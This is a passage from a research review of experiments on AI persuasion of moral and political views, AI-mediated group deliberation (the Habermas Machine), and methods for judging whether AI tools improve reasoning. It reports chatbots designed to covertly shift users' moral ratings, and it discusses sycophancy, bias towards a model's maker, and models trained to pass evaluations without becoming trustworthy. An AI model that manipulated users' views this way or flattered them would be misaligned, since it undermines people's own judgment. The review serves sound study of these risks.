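Among people with ratings to raise, the average rating for those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and was 4.7 about two weeks later. For acts where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 among the 47 people who returned. Ratings in the control condition barely changed.

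Both changes were towards the middle, which would also happen if some of the first ratings were extreme by chance. The control acts don't rule this out, because their average rating started near the middle, where this effect would be small. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation, but a fairer comparison would match each act with a control act that had the same starting score. They also say the effect grew over the two weeks, although the ratings didn't change significantly in that time.

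Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and the paper concludes from this that they were unaware of the manipulation. The evidence is weak, since someone can notice that a chatbot is taking a side and still find it no more convincing than another.

### Do moral views move as much as factual ones?

Moral judgments seem to change at least as easily as factual beliefs, but the experiments are too different to rank the effects precisely.

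| Study | What the researchers measured | Compared with | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | Belief in a conspiracy theory | An unrelated conversation | About 20% less belief | Still present after two months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political opinions | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points out of 100 | 36–42% left after a month (GPT-4o) |
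| Lyu and colleagues, first experiment | Moral inclinations | A chatbot with the opposite principles | Gaps of 0.90 and 0.98 standard deviations | Gaps of 0.53 and 0.73 after two weeks |
| Teng and colleagues | Ratings of immoral acts | A chatbot that avoided moral discussion | About half a point down or 1.2 points up, out of nine | Still present after two weeks |

The gaps Lyu and colleagues found look large partly because the two chatbots pushed participants' views in opposite directions. Each participant also had about 49 exchanges with the AI, compared with three rounds in the conspiracy study. Nobody followed the moral changes for longer than two weeks, so it is unknown whether they would last as long as the changes in conspiracy beliefs.

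The conspiracy and moral experiments also tested different kinds of views. In the conspiracy experiments, people chose a theory they already believed, often strongly. In the moral experiments, they mostly judged invented cases that some of them had probably never thought about. A person can easily change their mind about such a case without giving up anything they care about. None of the moral experiments tested whether a chatbot could change a conviction that the participant had named as important to them, such as a belief about abortion or eating meat. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could change someone's deepest values.

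### Four explanations for a change

When someone rates a belief differently after talking with an AI, the change may reflect new information, better reasoning, deference to the AI, or a wish to please the experimenter. Several of these can operate at once, and comparing ratings from before and after the conversation isn't enough to separate them.

**New information** is the easiest to test, because researchers can remove it and measure how much of the effect remains. In *Just the Facts*, removing the AI's facts eliminated about two-thirds of the effect, but it also removed the AI's reasoned arguments, so the experiment couldn't show which mattered more. Researchers could separate them by giving one group the facts with no argument, and another group an argument that uses only facts they already know. Trolley problems come close to the second design because the description contains all the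 relevant facts, so ChatGPT can't change people's judgments by telling them something new about the trolley.

If better reasoning explains the change, good reasons should change more minds than no reasons, and bad reasons should change fewer. In their third study, Landes and colleagues found only some sign that bad reasons changed fewer minds. They attribute the results to deference, but a recommendation without reasons may be enough to remind people of a reason they already know, since most people can think of one for sharing a pizza. Researchers could check this by using dilemmas in which the best reason is hard to think of. They could also test whether people apply the reason correctly to a new case once the AI is gone.

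Researchers often test for deference by telling some participants that the AI's words came from a human. In the trolley experiments, this made little difference. Costello and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and others that found the same for conspiracy theories. These results show that people don't defer to AI more than to human advisers, but they might defer equally to both. A more informative test is to give participants the AI's verdict without its reasons. Removing the reasons eliminated most of the effect on conspiracy beliefs but none of the effect on the bridge dilemma, which suggests that deference matters more for moral advice. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the AI was contradicting a firm belief in the conspiracy experiment and helping with an unfamiliar dilemma in the moral one. A better experiment would ask the same people both kinds of question,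 matched for how confident they were at the start.

Costello and colleagues combined three experiments on conspiracy beliefs, with 2,594 participants, and found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more. But even people with fairly low trust, one standard deviation below average, lowered their belief by about 11 points more than the control group did.

Participants' **wish to please the experimenter** is hard to rule out as an explanation, because anyone who talks to a persuasive chatbot can probably guess what the researchers hope to find. A control group that talks about cats doesn't feel this pressure. In *Just the Facts*, participants who knew the AI's aim in advance changed no more than the others, although people eager to please should presumably have changed more. Effects that last two months are also evidence against this explanation, since politeness probably wears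 off by then. But participants who answer the same questions for the same researchers may still want to seem consistent.

Researchers could do better by measuring people's views in an apparently unrelated survey, or by offering a choice with real stakes, such as whether to give part of their payment to charity. They could also tell some participants that they expect the AI to change people's minds and others that they expect it to fail. Any difference between the groups would show how much participants were trying to cooperate. Lyu and colleagues asked how people would vote on imaginary proposals, which avoids repeating the dilemmas but has no stakes for the participant.

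### Why a changed view may not be more considered

Someone who becomes less confident in a false conspiracy theory now has a more accurate belief, but they may not have thought about it more carefully, since an AI allowed to lie can also make people more confident in such theories. With moral views, there is no ground truth to show whether the new view is better, so the only way to judge it is by how the person reached it.

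Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of two chatbots, and the two groups' views moved in opposite directions. Someone who became more committed to moral rules might have become more utilitarian with the other chatbot. It is hard to call these new views considered judgments, because a considered judgment has to survive objections and each chatbot had instructions to argue from one theory. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot argued against whatever the participant already thought.

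An experiment could investigate this by having everyone talk to both chatbots in random order. If people were weighing the arguments, both orders should lead to roughly the same mix of views. If they mostly ended up agreeing with whichever chatbot they talked to last, their latest view would be no more considered than their first. None of the experiments described here used this design.

In the same way, an evening of trolley problems with a deontological chatbot might make the Ohio committee member warier of new laws in general and lead them to vote against *H. B. No. 469*. That change would have real consequences even if the member had thought no further about whether AI systems can suffer or who should pay for the damage they cause.

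A person's view can also become more considered without changing. Someone who argues with CONSIDER for an hour might hear the best case against their position, find a good answer to it, and give the same rating as before. Most of these experiments would count that conversation as having no effect.

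## Can AI help groups deliberate about values?

AI can help small groups agree on a written statement, and it can prepare people to discuss their disagreements better. The evidence comes mostly from strangers who met online for about an hour and had little at stake. The experiments measured how much people agreed and how well they argued, but not whether they reached the right conclusion.

### The Habermas Machine

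The Habermas Machine takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, call it a "caucus mediator", meaning one that consults each person privately and then proposes something they might all accept. The participants never talk to one another. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question:

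1. Each member writes a short paragraph giving their opinion and reasons, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses the paragraphs to draft 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, judging by what that member wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as if counting votes in an election, and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
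5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member privately criticises the chosen statement.
7. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the members rank those too.
8. The members choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. In one experiment with 75 groups of six, a randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator and earned a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. The others preferred the Habermas Machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. This is weak evidence about how the system would compare with an experienced mediator, because the human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and the experiment left out the criticism stage.

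In the three main experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it. To check this, the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms and then compare statements that used the criticisms with statements that ignored them. These participants ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher.

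Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other. A group that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average, roughly the rise you would get if one person joined the majority in one of every five groups split three to two.

Agreement did not rise among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. But they didn't discuss those opinions, so the experiment doesn't show that the Habermas Machine works better than an ordinary conversation. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the winning statement came from a human mediator, so the AI may not be essential.

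The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly in 2023 with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who spent three one-hour sessions on nine questions. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that a bias in the AI's statements caused these shifts. But everyone in the assembly used the Habermas Machine, so some people might have changed their minds just from spending time on the question.

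### How the voting rule can decide the result

Suppose five people discuss the Ohio bill, and the system drafts three statements:

- **A:** Ohio should pass the bill as written.
- **B:** Ohio should ban AI personhood and make owners pay for harm, but the law should say nothing about sentience.
- **C:** Ohio should pass nothing until scientists know more about AI sentience.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
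|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | A | B | C |
| Carla | A | B | C |
| Dev | C | B | A |
| Ellen | C | B | A |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. Three of the five people prefer A to B and three prefer A to C, so A wins. A "Rawlsian" rule, named after John Rawls, considers only the least satisfied person. At least one person ranks A last and at least one ranks C last, but nobody ranks B lower than second, so B wins.

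Neither rule is neutral. The first gives a bare majority its favourite even when there is a statement everyone ranks second, while the second could let one person block a statement that the other four love. Whoever builds the mediator has to decide how much a strong objection from a few people should count against the preference of many, which is itself a moral question that groups disagree about. A predecessor of the Habermas Machine tried several rules, from one that gave everyone equal weight to a Rawlsian one. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* points out that the rule is at least visible, so organisers can choose it openly and could give minorities more weight.

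The rules also differ in how easily people can cheat. If Ana pretended to rank B last, B would go from winning outright under the Rawlsian rule to tying with the other two drafts. The same lie would change nothing under the Schulze method, although people can sometimes manipulate that method too.

### Helping people think before they meet

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* tested a different approach, in which people talk to an AI before talking to one another. The final sample was 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by police.

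Everyone read a short briefing and then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to an AI "reflector", which asked about their views, knowledge and assumptions, and about how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing. The rest watched an unrelated video. The groups then discussed the policy by text chat.

The researchers scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed to assess parliamentary debates. It covers seven features of a message, including how well people justify their claims, whether they respect counterarguments, and whether they try to build consensus. A bare "I'm against it" scores low, while one participant scored much higher by suggesting that sick or injured Medicaid recipients could do 10 to 15 hours of light volunteering instead of the full work requirement.

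Groups that used the reflector scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those whose members reflected alone. An effect of 0.31 would put about 62% of the reflector groups above the median video group. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Reflecting alone didn't improve the discussions, and it made people's positions slightly more extreme.

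These results call for caution because the same AI model, Google's Gemma 4, served as both the reflector and the judge. It might have given higher scores to the kind of language that its own questions had encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with another Google model's and had people check 108 messages, and they report that the scoring was reliable. It is also unclear which part of the discussions improved, because none of the three features that looked most promising showed a statistically significant gain by itself over the video groups.

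The reflector seems to have affected when people changed their views more than how much they changed them. During the seven minutes, 30% of those who used it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who reflected alone and 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the group discussion, the average change was about the same in all three conditions.

Questions from an AI can also make people's views more moderate. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments, with 5,000 participants in total, in which an AI asked people to give the arguments for their position. In the first, on gun restrictions related to mental health, people with extreme views became more moderate if the AI questioned them than if they wrote down their reflections or only had an AI correct their grammar. In the second, which also covered abortion and voter ID, people with extreme views gave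 more money across party lines.

### Preparing people or drafting for them?

The Habermas Machine suits a committee that has to publish a position, because it produces a text and the reflector doesn't. Neighbours who have to live with a disagreement may benefit more from the reflector, because they may need a better conversation and the Habermas Machine replaces conversation with private writing.

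Mediators and reflectors also carry different risks. A biased mediator produces a statement that everyone can read and criticise, whereas a biased reflector would influence each person in a private chat that the others couldn't see. However, people who have used a reflector still have to defend their views to one another, so someone may challenge a bad idea that the AI encouraged.

No experiment has yet compared the two directly, and their results are on different scales. The reflector study included control groups that held a real discussion without AI help, a comparison that Tessler and colleagues lacked. The distance between the most opposed members of these control groups shrank by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 points in the reflector groups. Ordinary conversation can therefore bring people closer together, at least when they have read the same briefing and are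 chatting anonymously.

A group could also use both tools, with a reflector preparing each person before the mediator begins drafting.

### Talking to an AI version of the other side

People can't deliberate with opponents they refuse to meet. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,960 American Democrats and Republicans that tested whether talking to a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party would help.

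The first experiment measured how much people wanted to avoid such a conversation. They chose between three minutes of it and a period spent thinking about their own death, and the researchers adjusted the period until each person found the two equally unpleasant. On average, three minutes with a real opponent was as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.1 minutes for a chatbot.

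In another experiment, Democrats spent ten minutes asking a "Republican" chatbot about environmental policy. Afterwards they rated their warmth towards Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 among Democrats who had discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders. In a further test with both parties, 67% of people who had talked about immigration with a chatbot representing the other party chose to talk to a real opponent rather than think about death, compared with 61% of the control group.

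In the final experiment, the difference in warmth between the groups fell from 0.46 standard deviations immediately after the conversation to 0.05 a week later, too small to distinguish from zero. A chatbot like this might therefore be most useful shortly before a meeting.

The chatbot is also an imperfect substitute for a real opponent. On a five-point scale of support for environmentally friendly consumption, Republicans averaged 3.7, but the chatbot simulating them scored 3.1. Democrats still learned from it because their own guesses were even further off. Republicans began with a fairly accurate picture of Democrats, so they had less to learn from a chatbot that exaggerated Democratic views.

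### Use in real consultations

Governments and civic groups already use AI in public consultations, but mostly for simpler jobs than drafting a common position. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* examines 50 cases from 22 countries. The most common uses are analysing large numbers of comments, answering questions through chatbots, and translation, according to *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026), a summary by Bertelsmann Stiftung, which worked with the OECD on the study.

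People Powered's *AI is changing citizen participation* describes a community dialogue in Derry where an AI tool helps human facilitators find common ground. This is one of the closer parallels to the Habermas Machine. The facilitators remain in charge and can drop a suggestion that misses the point.

Larger consultations would need a way to combine far more opinions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* proposes splitting 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten. The AI would draft a statement for each group, combine the statements ten at a time, and then combine the ten results. People could check the text at every stage. But if one person in each group held the same unusual view, every group's statement might omit it, and the final statement would not show that a tenth of the residents held it.

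### Objections to AI mediation

A group can agree on something false or unjust. If all five people discussing the Ohio bill had missed the clause that makes owners responsible for harm, the Habermas Machine could have written a statement they all liked that called for adding such a clause. Tessler and colleagues accept that the system doesn't check facts and that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. They recommend using it within a larger process that includes a balanced range of participants, and note that citizens' assemblies often hear from experts.

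Experts could correct the mistake about the bill, but they couldn't show that a group had reached the right view of AI personhood. Tessler and colleagues' better reply is that a group statement doesn't have to claim that everyone agrees. It can record what people accept and what they still dispute, and members may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion. This aim is more modest than finding the right answer and closer to what the evidence supports. CONSIDER goes further and rejects convergence as a goal.

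The system might also weaken minority views, since a vague statement can easily win broad approval. Tessler and colleagues tested this by measuring how strongly each text supported or opposed the proposal. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. They had 29% of the influence on the first statements and 36% on the versions revised after criticism. In the earlier example, Dev and Ellen's criticisms of statement A might move the revised version towards B.

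This is good evidence that the system didn't ignore minorities, but the measure only shows which side a statement leans towards. Suppose Dev opposes the bill because he thinks AI systems may suffer, and the revised statement calls for delay because the bill is badly drafted. The statement would have moved towards Dev's position but left out his reason for holding it. The second model may also misjudge people who express themselves in unusual ways or in non-standard English. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests showing members the system's predictions so they can correct them, and warns that statements for very large groups could become short and bland.

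Finally, people may not feel that a statement written by a machine is theirs. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in deliberation, and the Habermas Machine's participants don't form any. Its designers acknowledge this loss, but argue that writing privately frees people from social pressure. In surveys, most participants felt they had influenced the result, and they almost never felt pushed towards a view. After two-thirds of the discussions, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph.

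That last result could mean that people had adopted the statement as their own, or only that the machine wrote better than they did after five minutes' thought. A stronger test would be whether they still defended the statement when they had something to lose by it. Unlike Tessler and colleagues' volunteers, legislators negotiating over the Ohio bill would have to answer to donors and voters, and would have good reasons to misstate what they would accept.

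## How can we tell whether a tool improves human reasoning?

Researchers can test whether an AI tool improves people's forecasts by comparing the forecasts with what happened, but for judgment about values they have to rely on indirect measures, such as how consistent people's views are or whether people still stand by a decision a month later. A tool can do well on any of these measures without improving anyone's reasoning, and it can look helpful on one and harmful on another.

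### Choosing what to improve

A designer has to decide what a tool is for before choosing how to measure its success. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call this "the goal problem". Depolarisation tools are meant to make opinions less extreme, the Habermas Machine to produce a statement that a group will endorse, and moral advisors to improve individual reasoning.

Each of these goals is a proxy for good deliberation, and a tool can achieve any of them without helping people deliberate well. People can move to the middle of an opinion scale and still despise their opponents. A group can endorse a statement because it is vague, and a person can reason carefully from a principle they have never questioned. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues see this as a version of the AI alignment problem, the difficulty of specifying what people want precisely enough that a system doesn't pursue something only correlated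 with it.

They give the example of someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale after a short conversation with an AI. Suppose 7 means strong support for stricter limits. The person may have reconsidered their position, but they may also have been tired of arguing, felt social pressure, or deferred to a machine that sounded authoritative. The new rating doesn't show which of these happened. A developer who trained a tool to produce such changes might end up with one that wears down people's convictions.

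CONSIDER aims for clearer values instead of moderation, but evaluating it still requires a way to measure clarity. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues propose testing how well users understand their own position and the opposing one. To test Nadia's understanding of the opposing position, researchers could ask her to write the best case against stricter limits before and after using the tool. People who oppose stricter limits could then say which version represents their view better, without knowing which she wrote first.

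### Accuracy on questions that events will settle

Accuracy is the most objective measure, but it applies only to factual claims, such as Nadia's prediction that immigration will lower wages in her city next year.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of AI help with forecasting. The researchers asked 991 people in November 2023 to answer six questions about the end of that year, such as how many commercial flights would be in operation on December 31. They randomly gave each person one of three assistants. One was GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another was the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar events have happened before). The control group had a much weaker model that refused to make forecasts.

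The table shows people's average error, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors on each question. Lower is better.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, good instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, biased instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The well-instructed assistant reduced error by 24% and the biased one by 28%, but the difference was not significant. Yet the biased assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. Its forecast of the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea that December was 471% too high, while the other assistant's was 20% too high.

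Part of this result is explained by an odd question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, which many people may have confused with Bitcoin's price. The biased assistant's users gave much higher answers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the well-instructed assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues hadn't planned this second analysis, so it is weaker evidence.

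In a forecasting trial by Schoenegger and colleagues, even an assistant designed to give bad advice improved people's forecasts. They suggest that discussing forecasts in numbers made people deliberate more. But people may have known so little about the answers that any rough figure helped. The trial can't separate these explanations, so it shows that people gave better answers but not that they reasoned better. It also had no group working without AI, so the gains are relative to a comparison group that used a weak assistant.

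Helping individuals can also harm a group. When many people forecast independently, their mistakes partly cancel out, but this works less well if they all consulted the same AI. A committee whose members all use one assistant would have the same problem. When the Bitcoin question was excluded, the biased assistant's users were individually more accurate than the control group, but their median forecasts had a larger error (0.28 compared with 0.15). With all six questions included, their medians were better than the control group's, so the trial is inconclusive on this point. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites other research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but harmed the wisdom of crowds.

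### How people use the tool

A newer pilot suggests that an average can hide very different results. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, had people forecast events on Polymarket, where people bet real money on future events. Some had help from one of four AI models. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better and someone who always answers 50% scores 25.

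| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who explored the question with the AI over several rounds | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.5, hardly better than those without it. But the nine who explored the questions with the AI did almost as well as the market. The nine who used it to check their guesses would have done better by answering 50% every time. Ming suggests that this group used the AI to reinforce their reasoning rather than challenge it.

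Ming sorted people into these styles after watching how they worked, so the pilot doesn't show that the style caused the result. Those who explored the questions also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives, so they might have been better forecasters anyway. The groups were also very small, at nine each.

As AI improves, people's accuracy with AI help also becomes a weaker measure of their own ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in mid-2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus up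 to May, found that the platform's professional forecasters still beat the bots in every comparison, but that the bots were better than the general public. Most people could now improve their forecasts by copying a good system's answers, without learning anything about forecasting.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, points out that waiting for events is a slow way to test forecasts. But a model tested on past events may have seen the outcomes in its training data or may find them in a web search. Telling it to pretend it doesn't know the outcomes isn't enough, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. A tool can also score well by answering only easy questions, so a fair comparison has to give everyone the same questions.

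### Better than the person, or better than the AI?

Researchers can compare people who use AI with similar people working alone, or with either the people or the AI alone, whichever does better. These two comparisons often lead to opposite conclusions.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Their 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier analysis. Both use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

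| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Results analysed | 370 | 1,955 |
| Person with AI, compared with a person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A difference of 0.53 means that the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. But on average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In the update, this comparison uses only 171 results because few experiments tested the AI alone.

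In a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did better on average than either alone when the person was stronger (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Two tasks from an experiment they describe show both results. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When people identified birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which again scored 73% alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's advice.

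The results also depended on the kind of task. In the 2024 study, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing between fixed options (−0.27). They did better on open-ended creative tasks (+0.19), though that difference could be due to chance. Voting on the Ohio bill means choosing between fixed options, while working out a position on AI personhood is closer to an open-ended task.

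Both analyses average results from very different tasks, so we can't use either to predict what a particular tool will do. The update has an extra source of error because AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI checked more.

For questions of value, nobody can measure how well the AI does alone, because that would require an answer key. Comparing a person using the AI with a person alone may also matter more, because some decisions, such as the Ohio committee member's vote, have to stay with people. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this reason for the comparison when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

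### Decision outcomes

A tool can improve people's predictions without improving what they do. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* describes a study of bakeries in which AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste but lowered total sales, which measuring accuracy alone would not have shown.

People ultimately care about outcomes, but luck affects them heavily. If a tool raised the share of decisions that turn out well from 60% to 65%, researchers would need roughly 1,500 decisions with the tool and 1,500 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They could collect that many for a bakery's daily orders, but not for career changes or votes on AI personhood.

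A tool can improve its record by steering people towards safe choices. If researchers count only failures, an assistant that always advises against changing jobs will look wise, because the count leaves out the better jobs people never took.

For questions of value, someone first has to decide what counts as a good outcome. If the Ohio bill passed and companies paid for more of the damage their AI systems caused, supporters would call it a success, but an opponent who thinks the bill wrongs sentient machines would not.

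### Blind ratings of reasoning

Raters could also score people's reasons without knowing who used the tool. They could check whether someone who changed their mind can say which argument persuaded them and answer an obvious objection to it. Someone who can only repeat the AI's conclusion probably deferred to it.

Argument quality is a better measure than accuracy for questions of value, because people who disagree about a conclusion may still agree on how good an argument for it is. But the *TASTE* results showed that even experts often disagree about quality.

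Ming warns that AI-assisted prose can sway expert raters through its fluency rather than its substance. If Nadia submits an essay she wrote with the tool, a high score may reflect the tool's writing. Researchers could have her explain her reasons aloud without the tool, then give raters a plain list of her premises and conclusions. Whoever prepares the list would have to be careful not to fix flaws in her argument.

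### Consistency

Consistency tests check whether people treat similar cases alike. Researchers might describe two families who want to immigrate and differ only in their country of origin, then ask a participant whether each should be admitted. If the answers differ, the participant either has a reason for treating the families differently or has discovered a prejudice of their own.

The test doesn't need an answer key, so it suits questions of value. But someone who rejects every family in the study will be perfectly consistent without having thought about any of them. Researchers could add pairs of cases that deserve different answers, such as a refugee and a person looking for a better job, but would then have to decide which differences matter, which is part of what people disagree about.

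Good reflection can also make someone less consistent for a while. If Nadia realises that her principle would exclude refugees she wants to admit, she may give conflicting answers until she revises it. A tool that rewarded immediate consistency would push her to settle the conflict too soon.

### Delayed endorsement

Researchers can also ask people days or weeks later whether they still approve of a decision or conversation. The delay gives people time to calm down, hear other opinions and see some of the consequences. Forethought proposes a similar goal for content feeds, which would optimise for "long-term user endorsement" instead of short-term engagement.

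People's satisfaction straight after using a tool is a poor measure of whether it improved their reasoning. Ming gave a separate group of 30 people a "Socratic" model that prompted them to reason instead of giving answers. They rated their satisfaction at only about 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, but 30% of them explored the questions in the way associated with good forecasts, compared with 21% of people with ordinary models. That difference is too small to rely on in such a small group, but a company that judged the tool by satisfaction would have dropped it whether or not the difference was real.

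Delayed endorsement suits questions of value because each person judges by their own values. This is also its main weakness, because a tool can change those values and so lead people to approve of its influence. If Nadia deferred to the AI, she may defend her new view a month later because she has got used to it, or she may have forgotten that she ever held another.

Researchers could test for this by running an experiment like Lyu and colleagues', in which two chatbots pushed people's views in opposite directions, and asking participants a month later how happy they are with the change. If both groups are equally happy, their approval is no evidence that either chatbot helped them think. Researchers could also show participants the best objection their chatbot left out, then ask again.

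### Asking people how much they thought

Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, argue that evaluations should cover both accuracy and how people reach a decision. They propose a questionnaire on cognitive engagement, the mental effort a person puts into a decision. For example, people might say whether a system "helped me to compare and contrast different options" or made them aware of their own assumptions. They adapted possible items from questionnaires used in education, but no validated scale exists yet.

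One prototype asks clinicians questions about treating back pain, such as whether a prediction has changed their initial judgment. In interviews, six spine specialists generally thought the questions wouldn't do much to help them reflect, because they already considered most of the relevant factors. They thought the questions would be more useful as reminders at the end of a tiring day, or for less experienced clinicians.

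A questionnaire could cover decisions about values, since its questions would be about how people reasoned and not what they decided. But people aren't always good judges of their own thinking. A persuasive assistant that presented three options and made two of them look foolish might leave users feeling that they had compared all three. Researchers could check their answers against behaviour, for example by asking them to name the main drawback of the option they chose.

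### Testing the AI instead of the user

Forethought proposes "epistemic virtue evals", a public set of tests for how trustworthy an AI system's answers are. They would include:

- **Bias towards its maker.** Testers give the AI two identical scenarios but swap the names of the organisations involved, to see whether it favours the company that built it.
- **Sycophancy.** Testers change the user's apparent opinion. An AI's assessment of the Ohio bill shouldn't improve because the user says they support it.
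- **Calibration.** Events to which the AI gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time.
- **Clarity.** The AI loses marks for hedging that hides what it is committing itself to.
- **Precision.** A program lists every claim that a careful reader could take from an answer and checks each one against sources.

Forethought wants to publish the results in rankings that journalists can use. It doesn't expect most people to read the rankings, but it thinks AI developers get better at whatever they can measure. It also suggests varying the tests so that developers don't train models that pass them without being more trustworthy.

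These tests would catch some tools that nobody should use for reflection, and they are much cheaper than following people for a month. The sycophancy test works even for questions of value, because a model that changes its moral assessment to suit the user is unreliable whatever the right answer is. But a model that gave every user the same bad moral argument would pass this test.

The tests also don't measure how a model affects its users. In the trial by Schoenegger and colleagues, an assistant told to be overconfident should have failed a calibration test, yet its users became more accurate. In Ming's pilot, people with access to the same models had average scores from 3.8 to 31.7, depending on how they used them. A model that passed every test might be so dependable that its users stopped checking its reasoning or practising their own.

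### Unaided performance

To find out whether people have learned anything, researchers have to test them without the tool. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), for example, uses people's scores on problems they work on alone as its main measure. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's results on logic puzzles with AI overestimated how well they later did without it.

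Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, show that a tool's measured effect depends heavily on when researchers test people. In three sessions over a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake. In each session they judged some items alone, discussed them with an AI, and then judged new items alone.

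People were about 21 percentage points more accurate after discussing an item with the AI. On the new items at the end of each session, their accuracy fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. On the items they judged before using the AI, their accuracy fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues think that short-term dependence or tiredness explains part of the larger fall. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show how much people's accuracy would have changed without it.

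A tool can raise people's scores on unaided tests without improving their reasoning, by drilling them on very similar problems, so the tests should include unfamiliar ones. Unaided performance can also be the wrong goal. For example, we don't usually judge a calculator by whether its users get better at mental arithmetic. For questions of value, unaided test scores have to be combined with another measure, such as blind ratings of the reasons people give without help.

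### A trial with three scores

The following trial and all its numbers are invented. Researchers want to test an AI assistant that helps people find mistakes in arguments about public policy. They write short arguments with known mistakes and score people by the percentage of the mistakes they find.

Researchers recruit 400 people, test them, and randomly divide them into two equal groups. One group works through a set of arguments with the assistant, and the other works through the same set with a printed guide to common mistakes. Everyone then judges new arguments without help, later that day and again a month later. The researchers vary which arguments people get at each stage so that a difficult set isn't mistaken for a loss of skill.

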